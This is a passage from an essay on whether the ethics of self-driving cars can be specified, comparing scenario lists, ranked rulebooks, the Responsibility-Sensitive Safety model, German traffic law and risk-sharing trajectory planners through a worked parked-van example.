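Liu and Feng maintain that the rarity of the critical events is what matters, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. That seems right for teaching a network to handle a given rare event, but it is wrong for completing a list, because the two imaginary cities have surprises equally often and differ only in how many kinds of surprise they have.

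Developers sample rare situations and search for failures rather than trying to list every case in advance. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, chosen because they show rare situations. Mobileye uses software to search for failures and treats fixing them as a separate job (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026, *Driving The Long Tail*). Both methods add to the known cases, but neither can show that the collection is complete.

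### The same geometry with a different duty

In the parked-van example, the cyclist on the car's left could be a police officer who is waving the car on. The van, the child, the distances and the speeds would all be unchanged, so the software's list of objects might be the same, including every number.

The officer's wave does change the judgement of the car's approach, though. A car that held 50 km/h past the van was now following a direction from someone with authority over traffic, who may also have had a better view of the kerb, rather than taking that risk undirected. Many people who would have blamed the car for its speed would now put some of the blame on the officer. The wave does not excuse hitting the child, and once the child is in view, in the last 15 m, the car must brake as hard as it would have without the wave.

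A school bus at the kerb, for example, occupies the same space whether or not its stop arm is out, but in Texas a driver may pass only if the arm is in. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, mention the difference between waiting in a line of traffic and being stuck in a procession. Edging forward is normal in traffic, but in a procession it may intrude on a funeral.

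Situations with different descriptions can also be essentially the same. *Dynasto* (2026), which describes a method for generating failures in simulation, gives the example of two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets. A comparison of low-level geometry may count these as two failures, although a driver would call them the same mistake. The method therefore regroups failures by events such as lane changes and braking.

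Engineers have to group scenarios to shorten their lists. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a process that covers combinations of features, samples realistic numbers for each, sorts the results into clusters and keeps the centre of each cluster as the test. If the clustering compares scenarios in metres and km/h, the officer and the ordinary cyclist fall into the same cluster, and one test represents both. Richer descriptions can also miss such differences. *WM-Cov* sorts scenarios by six things, including where they occur, how the road users interact and why the situation is risky, but not by who has authority or who is at fault.

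One reply is that the officer's wave is a physical event like any other. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, and here the other difference is a uniform and a moving arm. Engineers can add "person directing traffic" to the list of features. Some developers are moving in this direction. Mobileye is building a software layer that sits above its trajectory planner and interprets context, and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, told investors that driving is "not just a geometric perception problem", according to Schwiger in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

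The reply covers only the details that someone has thought of. The uniform might be a costume, the wave might be meant for somebody else, and the same gesture from a teenager on a bicycle carries no authority. Each correction adds another feature, and nobody can say in advance how many corrections will be needed. So this objection succeeds against any list made only of positions and speeds, but against richer lists it becomes a case of the problem with the thirteenth feature. It can still help engineers find missing features such as roles, permissions and past conduct, which are easy to leave out because they barely affect the geometry.

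### Can ethics be written down as rules?

Some philosophers doubt that any set of rules could produce the right verdict, even from a complete description of the situation.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the most modest version of this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule wanted peace and quiet, and they never considered how much of it they would give up for children's pleasure. Hart calls this the open texture of rules, meaning that their central cases are clear but their borderline cases are unsettled.

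Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot provide for every case in advance. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully settled what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. He concedes that people could provide for everything in advance if the world had only a finite number of features and they knew all the ways these could combine. He calls this a world fit for "mechanical" jurisprudence. The table of twelve features describes such a world, but real roads do not meet these conditions.

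Traffic law contains many terms with open texture, such as "potential hazards" in the Uniform Vehicle Code's rule on speed. A child playing at the kerb is clearly a hazard, but the code doesn't settle whether a parked van with nobody in sight is one. An engineer who lists the van as a hazard has to make that decision.

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argues that a kind person reliably sees what a situation calls for but cannot fully write this ability down as a code. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong to that person in some cases, even if they haven't changed their mind, because no general formula could capture their view.

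McDowell argues that people can act consistently in ethics without a formula, because they already do so in arithmetic. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2, reaches 1,000 and continues 1,004, 1,008, sincerely believing that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can state another rule, but the pupil could misapply that one too. People agree in arithmetic because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and no formula guarantees that they will agree.

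The comparison with arithmetic removes an objection to the idea that ethics cannot be codified, but gives the idea little support. The support comes from the claim that every ethical code turns out to have exceptions, which is a generalization from the codes people have tried so far. The comparison is also less worrying for an engineer than for a philosopher, because calculators add 2 correctly.

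Jonathan Dancy argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may not count in favour of it in another. Most views hold that it always does, even when something else outweighs it, and a code would be built from features that work this way. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If I then learn that you stole it from a library, my having borrowed it from you is no longer any reason to return it to you, not even an outweighed one. Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, a position known as particularism.

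The same argument applies to a red light, which is normally a reason to stop, but not when a police officer is waving traffic through. If a planner gives closeness to a cyclist the same penalty in every situation, its designers have assumed that a reason always counts the same way, which Dancy rejects.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser apply these ideas to autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They argue that if no list of rules can capture moral judgement, then replicating it takes a further ability, such as moral imagination or the capacity to perceive a fact as a moral consideration. In their view, robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, so it is wrong to deploy a weapon with the aim of replicating human judgement. They add that even if a machine's decisions matched the best human ones, it would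 not be making them for the right reasons.

The point about reasons does not affect the list, because a car that always did the right thing would meet any specification, whatever went on inside it. The claim about ability is weak where it moves from "no rules can capture this" to "no machine can do this". Goodall points to translation, where programs that learned from examples did much better than the rules experts had spent years writing. A driving system might likewise learn from examples how to respond to an officer's wave. Goodall also warns that such a system may copy what people do instead of what they believe is right, for instance by pushing another car into oncoming traffic to save itself, and that nobody can easily tell why it acted as it did.

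If ethics does resist codification, that is a bigger problem for judging the car's behaviour than for producing it. A trained network can work without a written standard, but engineers need some statement of what the car should have done before they can say that it behaved wrongly.

Philosophers called generalists reply that principles explain the exceptions. In their view, the duty was always to return the book to its rightful owner. American traffic codes typically state a rule and its exception together, telling drivers to obey signals unless a police officer directs otherwise. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that Dancy could be right about reasons without threatening principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. An engineer can do this by making the penalty for one feature depend on the values of others, which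 is routine.

People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, largely in agreement with each other. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue that nobody could do this if nothing linked the examples. A particularist can answer that people link the examples through a skill in seeing resemblances, and that a principle with an endless series of "unless" clauses does not count as a principle.

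I don't think the engineer has to wait for the philosophers here — 

the dispute makes little practical difference to a specification written today. Nobody has produced a complete set of principles, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. What generalism does offer is a reason to expect that careful work on rules will pay off, with each well-explained exception covering cases that its authors never saw.

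### Classes instead of instances

Engineers can answer all four objections more simply by saying that they never needed to list every instance. Traffic law doesn't list situations one by one either. A requirement about "anyone who could emerge from behind an obstruction closer than the car's stopping distance" covers people behind vans, buses and hedges, including a child in red boots, without listing any of these details.

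Describing situations by class removes the need to list the 16.7 million scenarios individually, and it shortens the long tail considerably. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa on the road are three kinds of surprise but one class, "solid object in the lane". The 200,000 kinds in the second imaginary city might fit into a few hundred classes. But some surprises will still belong to no class, and others, like the waving officer, will belong to a class whose usual requirement is wrong for them.

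Classes also work better for stating requirements than for testing them. Ideally, every member of a class would give the same result, but Kuhn and colleagues admit that this is not always achievable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows how far driving software can fall short of this ideal. Its tests of eight autopilots exposed failures in cases that were not among the most critical, and some autopilots had so many of these failures that testing only the critical cases became "completely ineffective". End-to-end systems, which learn the whole task from sensors to steering, had many more of them than systems built from separate modules. A car that stops for a child at 15 m may therefore still fail at 20 m, so testers need statistics to decide how many members of a class to try.

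This reply is weakest against the objection that new kinds of situation can always arise on the road, and against Hart's point that people have not settled what they want in cases they have never considered. Better descriptions can solve most of the problems with combinations and geometry, and engineers can write requirements for the classes of situation they know without settling the argument between particularists and generalists. Those requirements must also state what the car does when no class fits. Goodall suggests that it should "brake and evade", but when there is a cyclist on the left or an ambulance behind, choosing that default is also a decision about who bears the risk.

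## Can general rules take the place of a list?

Engineers could instead write a few general rules, rank them by importance and leave the car to work out what they require in each situation. D'Amato and colleagues propose that the driving system must maintain its duty of care to every road user, actively avoid harm and follow the traffic code, in that order of importance.

### Duty of care before the traffic code

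The order of the rules matters when they conflict, as when a car can avoid someone only by crossing a double yellow line. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes, who worked on the rules with colleagues at Ford, discusses a car that crosses into an empty lane to avoid a cyclist. This may violate the traffic code, but Gerdes maintains that it does not break the law, because the manoeuvre is necessary and the car keeps its duty of care to everyone else.

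American law reaches this result mainly through the necessity defence. A defendant who uses it admits breaking a rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues quote, require an imminent threat of significant harm that the defendant did not intentionally cause. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done. A car that only crosses a painted line passes this test easily, but one that swerves into an area its sensors cannot see may look negligent. In Texas a driver might not need the defence. The state's highest criminal court wrote in *Leming v. Texas* that a driver commits no offence by prudently moving out of the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

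Outside emergencies, the car must obey explicit rules, including speed limits that human drivers routinely ignore. Where the law is vague, the car may choose the interpretation that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. For example, it may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and cross the centre line to pass it.

To turn the rules into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw envelopes around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest distance to another road user that satisfies the duty, and it varies with speed, road surface and who the other person is. The collision envelope is the outline of the car plus a small margin for sensor error. Anyone the software expects to enter the collision envelope is an "imminent hazard", and the planner then searches for a path in this order:

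1. It looks for a path that avoids the collision, keeps everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, it lets the hazard, but nobody else, come inside the duty-of-care envelope.
3. If that fails too, it may break the traffic code, provided that the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
4. If it cannot avoid the collision at all, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still keeping everyone else outside the envelope.

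In the parked-van example, the first three steps fail, which leaves braking in the lane.

D'Amato and colleagues say that this "cleanly resolves dilemma situations", because the car never compares one person's injuries with another's. Gerdes argues that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. People who follow the rules of the road would then have nothing to fear from a car that is trying to save someone else. Gerdes adds that no car could predict the injuries from each option, and that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

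The rules give an answer in most trolley cases, but not always the popular one. A car heading for five people would not swerve into a sixth, although most people approve of diverting Foot's trolley. The argument about who created the conflict is also weaker than it looks, because the rules count both a falling tree and a toddler as imminent hazards, though neither has broken a duty to anyone. For the toddler, the remaining argument is that a car should not spread danger to new people, which is plausible but needs its own defence.

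The rules also don't settle some cases. If two children step out from opposite sides and the car can miss only one, both are imminent hazards. Hitting either child satisfies the fourth step equally well, unless one impact would be slower.

### Scoring and ranking paths

A planner compares many paths, so it needs a precise way to tell which of two paths follows the rules better. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used on driverless cars at nuTonomy, which Aptiv owned at the time.

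A rule is a function *r* that gives each possible outcome *x* a score *r*(*x*) of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. A speed rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h, and a rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy the car transfers to them. The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule, because a car that cannot avoid hitting someone should still slow down.

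A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Given two rules, the designers can rank one above the other, give them equal rank or leave them unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

*x* may do worse than *y* on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own place in the order, the comparison works like alphabetical order, and the second rule matters only when the outcomes tie on the first. Censi and colleagues prove that the comparison never ranks *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*.

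The parked-van example needs only three rules. In the table, a collision's score is the square of the impact speed in metres per second, which is proportional to the energy. A swerve is assumed to hit the cyclist at 5 m/s.

| Rule | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Slow to 30 km/h before the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit the child | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not hit the cyclist | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Do not delay traffic (seconds) | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

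If the designers merge the two collision rules by adding their scores, braking scores 64 and swerving 25, so the car swerves. If they instead rank hitting someone who was not in danger above hitting someone who was, the car brakes, because braking does better on the cyclist's rule, which ranks higher, though worse on the child's. The duty-of-care hierarchy gives the same result.

The designers might also decline to rank the child against the cyclist. Braking is then worse on one rule, swerving is worse on the other, and no higher rule compensates for either. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other under the rulebook, so the car's action depends on how the planner chooses when the rulebook doesn't determine the choice. The same happens if the designers give the two rules equal rank without merging them.

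All three rulebooks agree on one thing. Slowing down before the van beats both other paths, provided that delay ranks below hitting people.

Censi and colleagues regard gaps in the order as useful, because they leave engineers free to settle details that don't matter to the people who write the rulebook. This makes sense for a car passing a stationary vehicle. In one of their experiments, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when its rulebook put clearance first, and stayed in its lane when the rulebook put lane keeping first. But the choice between a child and a cyclist is not such a detail. Censi and colleagues themselves argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

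They also show how this division of labour could work. A company can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish an incomplete rulebook and let each manufacturer finish it. But a new rule near the top could reverse existing preferences, and an overlooked consideration, such as a police officer's authority, may belong there.

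Rulebooks are much shorter than a list of 16.7 million scenarios. nuTonomy's had about 15 rules for a limited operational design domain, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". However, *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for driving systems, assumes that different driving contexts require different priorities, and offers its own orderings only as baselines. If priorities do depend on context, engineers still need a list of contexts, although a much shorter one.

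### Choosing before anyone knows the outcome

The table compares finished outcomes, and slowing down ranks first because the child steps out. If nobody steps out, a car that stays at 50 km/h scores zero on every rule and a car that slows loses 2.4 s, so the same rulebook ranks staying at 50 km/h above slowing. The car has to choose its speed before it is clear whether anyone will step out.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts the method to this problem. Each path now has a range of possible scores on each rule. A risk measure ρ reduces that range to one number, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold γ says how much risk is acceptable. The path's new score on the rule is

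max(ρ − γ, 0),

so every path below the threshold counts as equally good on that rule.

Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. A pedestrian might trip into the road whatever the car does, or might take the car's slowing as an invitation to cross.

| Path | Chance of a collision | Impact speed squared | Average | Other cost |
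|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slightly slower traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Held-up traffic, discomfort |
| Move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken lane rule |

If a collision risk of one in 1,000 is acceptable, the car should keep going. With a stricter limit, it should stop or move over, depending on how much drifting out of the lane the designers tolerate. Slowing gently has the highest average, because it encourages people to step into the road, but it is the best path if the designers look only at the worst case and set the threshold between 175 and 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every choice of measure and threshold. The probabilities are invented, so the example is not evidence of how pedestrians behave, but it shows that people who agree on the rules and their order can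 still prefer four different paths.

Thresholds also fix a problem with strict priority. Suppose a child steps out at one van in 100 million. With a threshold of zero, even that average risk outranks any amount of delay, so the car slows down at every van. It would also have to slow to walking pace wherever a child might be hiding. With a threshold of 0.0001, the car slows only if the chance of a child is above about one in 640,000 (0.0001 divided by 64). In ordinary traffic, the threshold determines most of what the car does, even though ranking safety above delay looked like the important ethical decision.

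### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, try to express the duty of care itself as mathematics. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five rules of common sense:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
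- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car behind is travelling at *v*ᵣ and the car in front at *v*f. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at *b*max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond (here ρ is a time, not a risk measure), during which it may even be accelerating at *a*. It then brakes at *b*min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

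*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*min − *v*f² / 2*b*max,

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s², the gap is 23 m. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 7 m/s², the gap falls to 11 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. Very cautious values would make a car treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, which would block traffic.

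RSS defines a proper response, usually braking, for when a gap becomes too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly and nobody exceeds the assumed limits, there will be no collisions. The car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic.

The proof assumes that every road user behaves properly, but a dilemma usually starts when someone doesn't. If another road user has responded improperly, RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre, which it defines as one that prevents the collision altogether. If no such manoeuvre exists, the formal definitions include no requirement to make the impact less severe. No sensible manufacturer would program a car to brake at only 4 m/s² in the parked-van example, but that car would still satisfy a braking requirement with *b*min set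 at 4, even though it would hit the child at 41 km/h instead of 29.

D'Amato and colleagues point out that RSS also does not specify when a car may break a traffic rule to avoid harm. They note that its following distance is considerably longer than the legal duty of care requires. A wide margin is safer in ordinary traffic but can close off an escape route in an emergency. RSS does not explicitly handle dilemmas, but Gerdes points out that a car that follows it will still do something when a collision is unavoidable, whether or not anyone chose that behaviour.

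### When fault comes before harm

RSS is mainly a theory of who is responsible for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian who waits at a zebra crossing while the car has a green light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, so it may approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". The car must be more careful on a typical residential street, where pedestrians have priority. At the crossing, many drivers would slow down anyway if the pedestrian was a distracted eight-year-old.

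An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows the same problem in a planner. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the researchers made avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault a higher priority than avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed than in the first case.

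This case shows that the designers chose a harder impact in exchange for a better legal position. That choice would be hard to defend if the vehicle in the wrong lane were a bicycle ridden by a child. But the case was staged, with low speeds and no pedestrians, so it doesn't show that fault-based rules cause more injuries on real roads. They may well cause fewer, since a car that never drives into the opposite lane is easier for others to predict.

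The duty-of-care hierarchy avoids the worst of this. It requires the car to do everything physically possible for a person who has broken the rules, short of endangering others. It does not allow the car to put one person at slight risk to spare another a serious injury, and for this purpose every collision counts as a harm, whatever its severity.

### The tie that German law leaves open

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. It therefore held that nobody can clearly standardize such decisions or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission also rejected any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and any offsetting of one victim against another, but it accepted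 that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

In 2021 the German parliament wrote some of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance, ranking human life highest. If it must choose between human lives, it may not weight them by personal characteristics.

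The first part would fit easily into a rulebook that ranks protecting people above protecting property. The second part restricts what the scores may contain. Neither part determines whether the car should protect the child or the cyclist, because both lives have the highest rank and the car may not prefer the child for being a child.

The ban on considering personal characteristics is also hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce harm. Age affects how badly a person is hurt at a given speed, so software that predicts injuries accurately will treat old and young people differently, even if no engineer intended it. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that a car minimizing harm might aim for cyclists wearing helmets because they are more likely to survive. It is not obvious that a helmet is a personal characteristic under the statute.

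The German commission says that dilemmas resist standardization, and D'Amato and colleagues say that a short hierarchy resolves them, but they are largely answering different questions. A rule can give a definite instruction even if people dispute its ethics. The commission is right that no program will satisfy everyone, but a car on the road still needs an instruction, and its behaviour should not be left to chance.

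### Do law and ethics coincide?

The legal scholar Henry Prakken doubts that designers need to consider ethical dilemmas separately. According to D'Amato and colleagues, he argued in a 2017 article on Dutch traffic law that the traffic code and ethics embody the same values, safety and efficiency, so their requirements overlap almost completely. Case law resolves many of the remaining conflicts. For example, courts have accepted that a driver may run a red light to get an injured person to hospital.

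Prakken's view fits the bicycle and the double yellow line very well. It is less convincing for choices where the law permits either option, such as leaving a cyclist 1.5 m or 2 m of space. Law and ethics also coincide partly because some legal terms rely on ethical judgement. When a statute requires "reasonable" care, a driver can comply only by making the same judgement that an ethical theory would require. A human driver can make that judgement on the spot, but an engineer has to specify it as a number beforehand. Prakken recognised this difficulty and suggested that industry standards could help to define such terms.

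The choice of numbers can decide whether the child is hit. Suppose the child has come only a little way into the road, and the car could just clear the child by swerving 0.6 m to the left. The cyclist is 1.5 m from the side of the car, so the swerve leaves a gap of 0.9 m. If engineers have set the duty-of-care envelope beside a cyclist at 1 m, the car must stay in its lane and hit the child. If they have set it at 0.8 m, the car may swerve, and nobody is hurt. Both figures sound reasonable, and the three rules give no reason to prefer either.

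Ordinary driving instructions have the same problem. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to express the junction rules of the British Highway Code in a logical language that both people and software can read. Under Rule 171, drivers should wait for a "safe gap" before moving off. People know roughly what that means, but a computer may need further rules to supply the missing common sense.

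### Good driving as what people may expect

In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) interpret "reasonable" in terms of what road users expect of each other. Four of the seven main authors work at Waymo and the rest at universities. The paper calls good driving "Drivership" and defines it as what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. This differs from what drivers usually do, since people expect some others to speed but do not think they ought to. It also excludes improvements that would make the roads better but that nobody is yet obliged to make.

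Fraade-Blanar and colleagues begin with Henry Bliss, the first person known to have died in a car crash in the United States. In New York in 1899, he had got out of a streetcar and was helping a companion down when a car hit him. A parked truck had forced the car to pass unusually close to the streetcar. The city had no traffic code yet, and a court acquitted the driver. The questions are much the same as for the parked van, namely whether the driver should have slowed before entering the narrow gap and whether Bliss should have looked.

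Drivership concerns how a driver behaves, not the result. A driver can do everything that others could fairly expect and still be in a severe crash, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues hold that the risk in such a case can still count as reasonable. This is sensible up to a point, because any car can meet a child it has no chance of avoiding. But it also makes the verdict on a crash depend heavily on the standard of comparison, which the company that operates the cars is helping to write.

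One way to make the standard precise is to model a good driver and compare the car with the model. Waymo's model represents a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the conflict. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two others. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared these two with recordings of human drivers in a 2024 study, to test whether they represent a "careful and competent" driver. One model generally responded to hazards later than the human drivers, and the other earlier. A small difference in response time would change how the car is judged in the parked van case. If a good driver needs 0.7 s to start braking instead of 0.5 s, the impact speed that counts as unavoidable rises from 29 to about 37 km/h.

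Like Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica crash, these models mostly take the approach speed as given. The broader definition of Drivership also covers the approach, but only where people share an expectation about it. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that a society may hold several conflicting beliefs about some kinds of driving, with none dominant. Most people probably agree that a car should slow down near a school at drop-off time. It is much less clear that they agree on how much it should slow for a parked van with nobody in sight, or on how close it may come to a cyclist to avoid hitting a child.

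## Can the problem be specified as a fair sharing of risk?

Expectations about good driving do not settle how close a car may come to a cyclist to avoid hitting a child. Some engineers and philosophers would therefore ask how much risk each person should carry, instead of whom the car should hit. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its expected harm. If a car taking a certain path has a 50% chance of hitting a cyclist, and the harm would be 0.4 on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury), the cyclist's risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

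This kind of planner calculates a risk for each person on every path it considers, in quiet traffic as well as in emergencies. It still has to detect people but not dilemmas, because a dilemma is just a situation in which every path carries a high risk. Its designers also avoid writing a rule for choosing between two lives, a choice the German ethics commission thought nobody could standardize.

The designers' choices still affect who gets hurt. Suppose a fleet leaves cyclists slightly less room, which adds a one in ten million chance of a fatal collision each time a car overtakes. Over a billion overtakings, about 100 more cyclists will die. Many people would find this less objectionable than aiming at someone, since nobody selected the victims, but the deaths would still result from the designers' decision about how much room to leave.

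### Putting a price on risk

Goodall proposed in 2016 that driverless cars should use risk management, which other fields already apply to hazards such as radiation and floods. The software lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, and compares the totals. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car has stopped behind a lorry that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would reveal the light, but the sensors might have missed a car in the blind spot. The software weighs the value of seeing the light against the small chance of a crash. Google and later Waymo described this kind of calculation in several patents (Krügel and Uhl, 2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*), though a patent doesn't show what a company's cars do.

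To compare deaths with delays, the planner needs a common unit, and Goodall mentions money. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those prices, losing 2.4 s by slowing down for the parked van costs one passenger about 0.9 cents. If one child in 20 would die from an impact at 29 km/h (an invented figure), each impact has an expected cost of $470,000 in deaths alone. Slowing down is then worthwhile if a child steps out at more than about one in every 53 million vans. If the car also delays three people behind it, the threshold becomes one in 13 million.

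This method always recommends some action, whereas rules can conflict. It also accounts for probabilities, which a strict ranking ignores. A car that must avoid hitting other vehicles above all else might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing one, even if braking would have led to a gentle collision. After a crash, investigators could retrace the calculation and regulators could change the numbers.

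Goodall, however, doesn't think adding up expected deaths is enough. The $9.4 million figure helps governments choose between safety improvements, but it doesn't entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill someone. Goodall suggests that the weight given to a life should rise faster than the probability of death, so one person facing a 90% chance of dying counts for more than nine people facing 10% each.

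### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn the idea into working software. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates each person's risk on each one.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky for someone, and valid.
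3. It takes the best level that contains any paths and gives each path in it a cost.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with a spread of uncertainty around the likeliest route. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. If two road users with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ meet at a relative speed *s*, the first one's speed changes by

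Δ*v*₁ = *s* × *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

When a 1,500 kg car hits a 25 kg child at 29 km/h, the child's speed changes by about 28.5 km/h and the car's by 0.5. The planner converts this change into harm with an S-shaped curve,

*H* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂)),

where *c*₂ depends on the area of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that *H* tracks the probability of a serious injury. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, and they deliberately left out age and sex.

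Five principles then determine how the planner treats the risks:

- **Total risk.** *J*B is the average of everyone's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- **Equality.** *J*E is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every pair.
- **The worst-off.** *J*M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The power reduces the influence of this term, because harm is never more than 1. The principle is also known as maximin and goes back to the philosopher John Rawls.
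- **Responsibility.** *J*R removes a share of a person's risk from the total if that person helped to create the danger. The share is always less than 1, so that nobody's risk stops counting altogether.
- **Maximum acceptable risk.** A cap makes a path invalid if the path puts too much risk on someone.

The first four form a cost,

*J*risk = *w*B(*J*B − *J*R) + *w*E*J*E + *w*M*J*M,

where the weights *w* say how much each principle matters. On ordinary journeys the planner adds costs for discomfort and slow progress. If no path is valid, it considers risk alone. The cap works a little like Wongpiromsarn's threshold, except that risks below it still count.

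Responsibility is the least developed of the five principles. A driver who breaks a traffic rule or is about to hit someone from behind bears a share of responsibility, and every motor vehicle bears a small share because its mass makes it dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of these shares to future research. They also accept that a planner can hardly distinguish someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone who is fleeing for their life.

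### The principles disagree about the van

The probabilities and harms in this table are invented. They describe the moment when the child has stepped out 15 m ahead of the car. The cyclist's harm is higher than the child's because other traffic could run over the cyclist after a fall.

| | Brake straight | Swerve left |
|---|---|---|
| Child's risk | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
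| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Total risk | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A car that minimizes total risk brakes in a straight line, because the total is 0.02 lower than if it swerves. A car that protects whoever faces the highest risk swerves, as does one that tries to equalize risks. But Geisslinger and colleagues define the worst-off person by harm alone, which means the car should brake, because the cyclist could be hurt more badly than the child. Protecting the worst-off person therefore means swerving if the definition takes probability into account, and braking if it doesn't.

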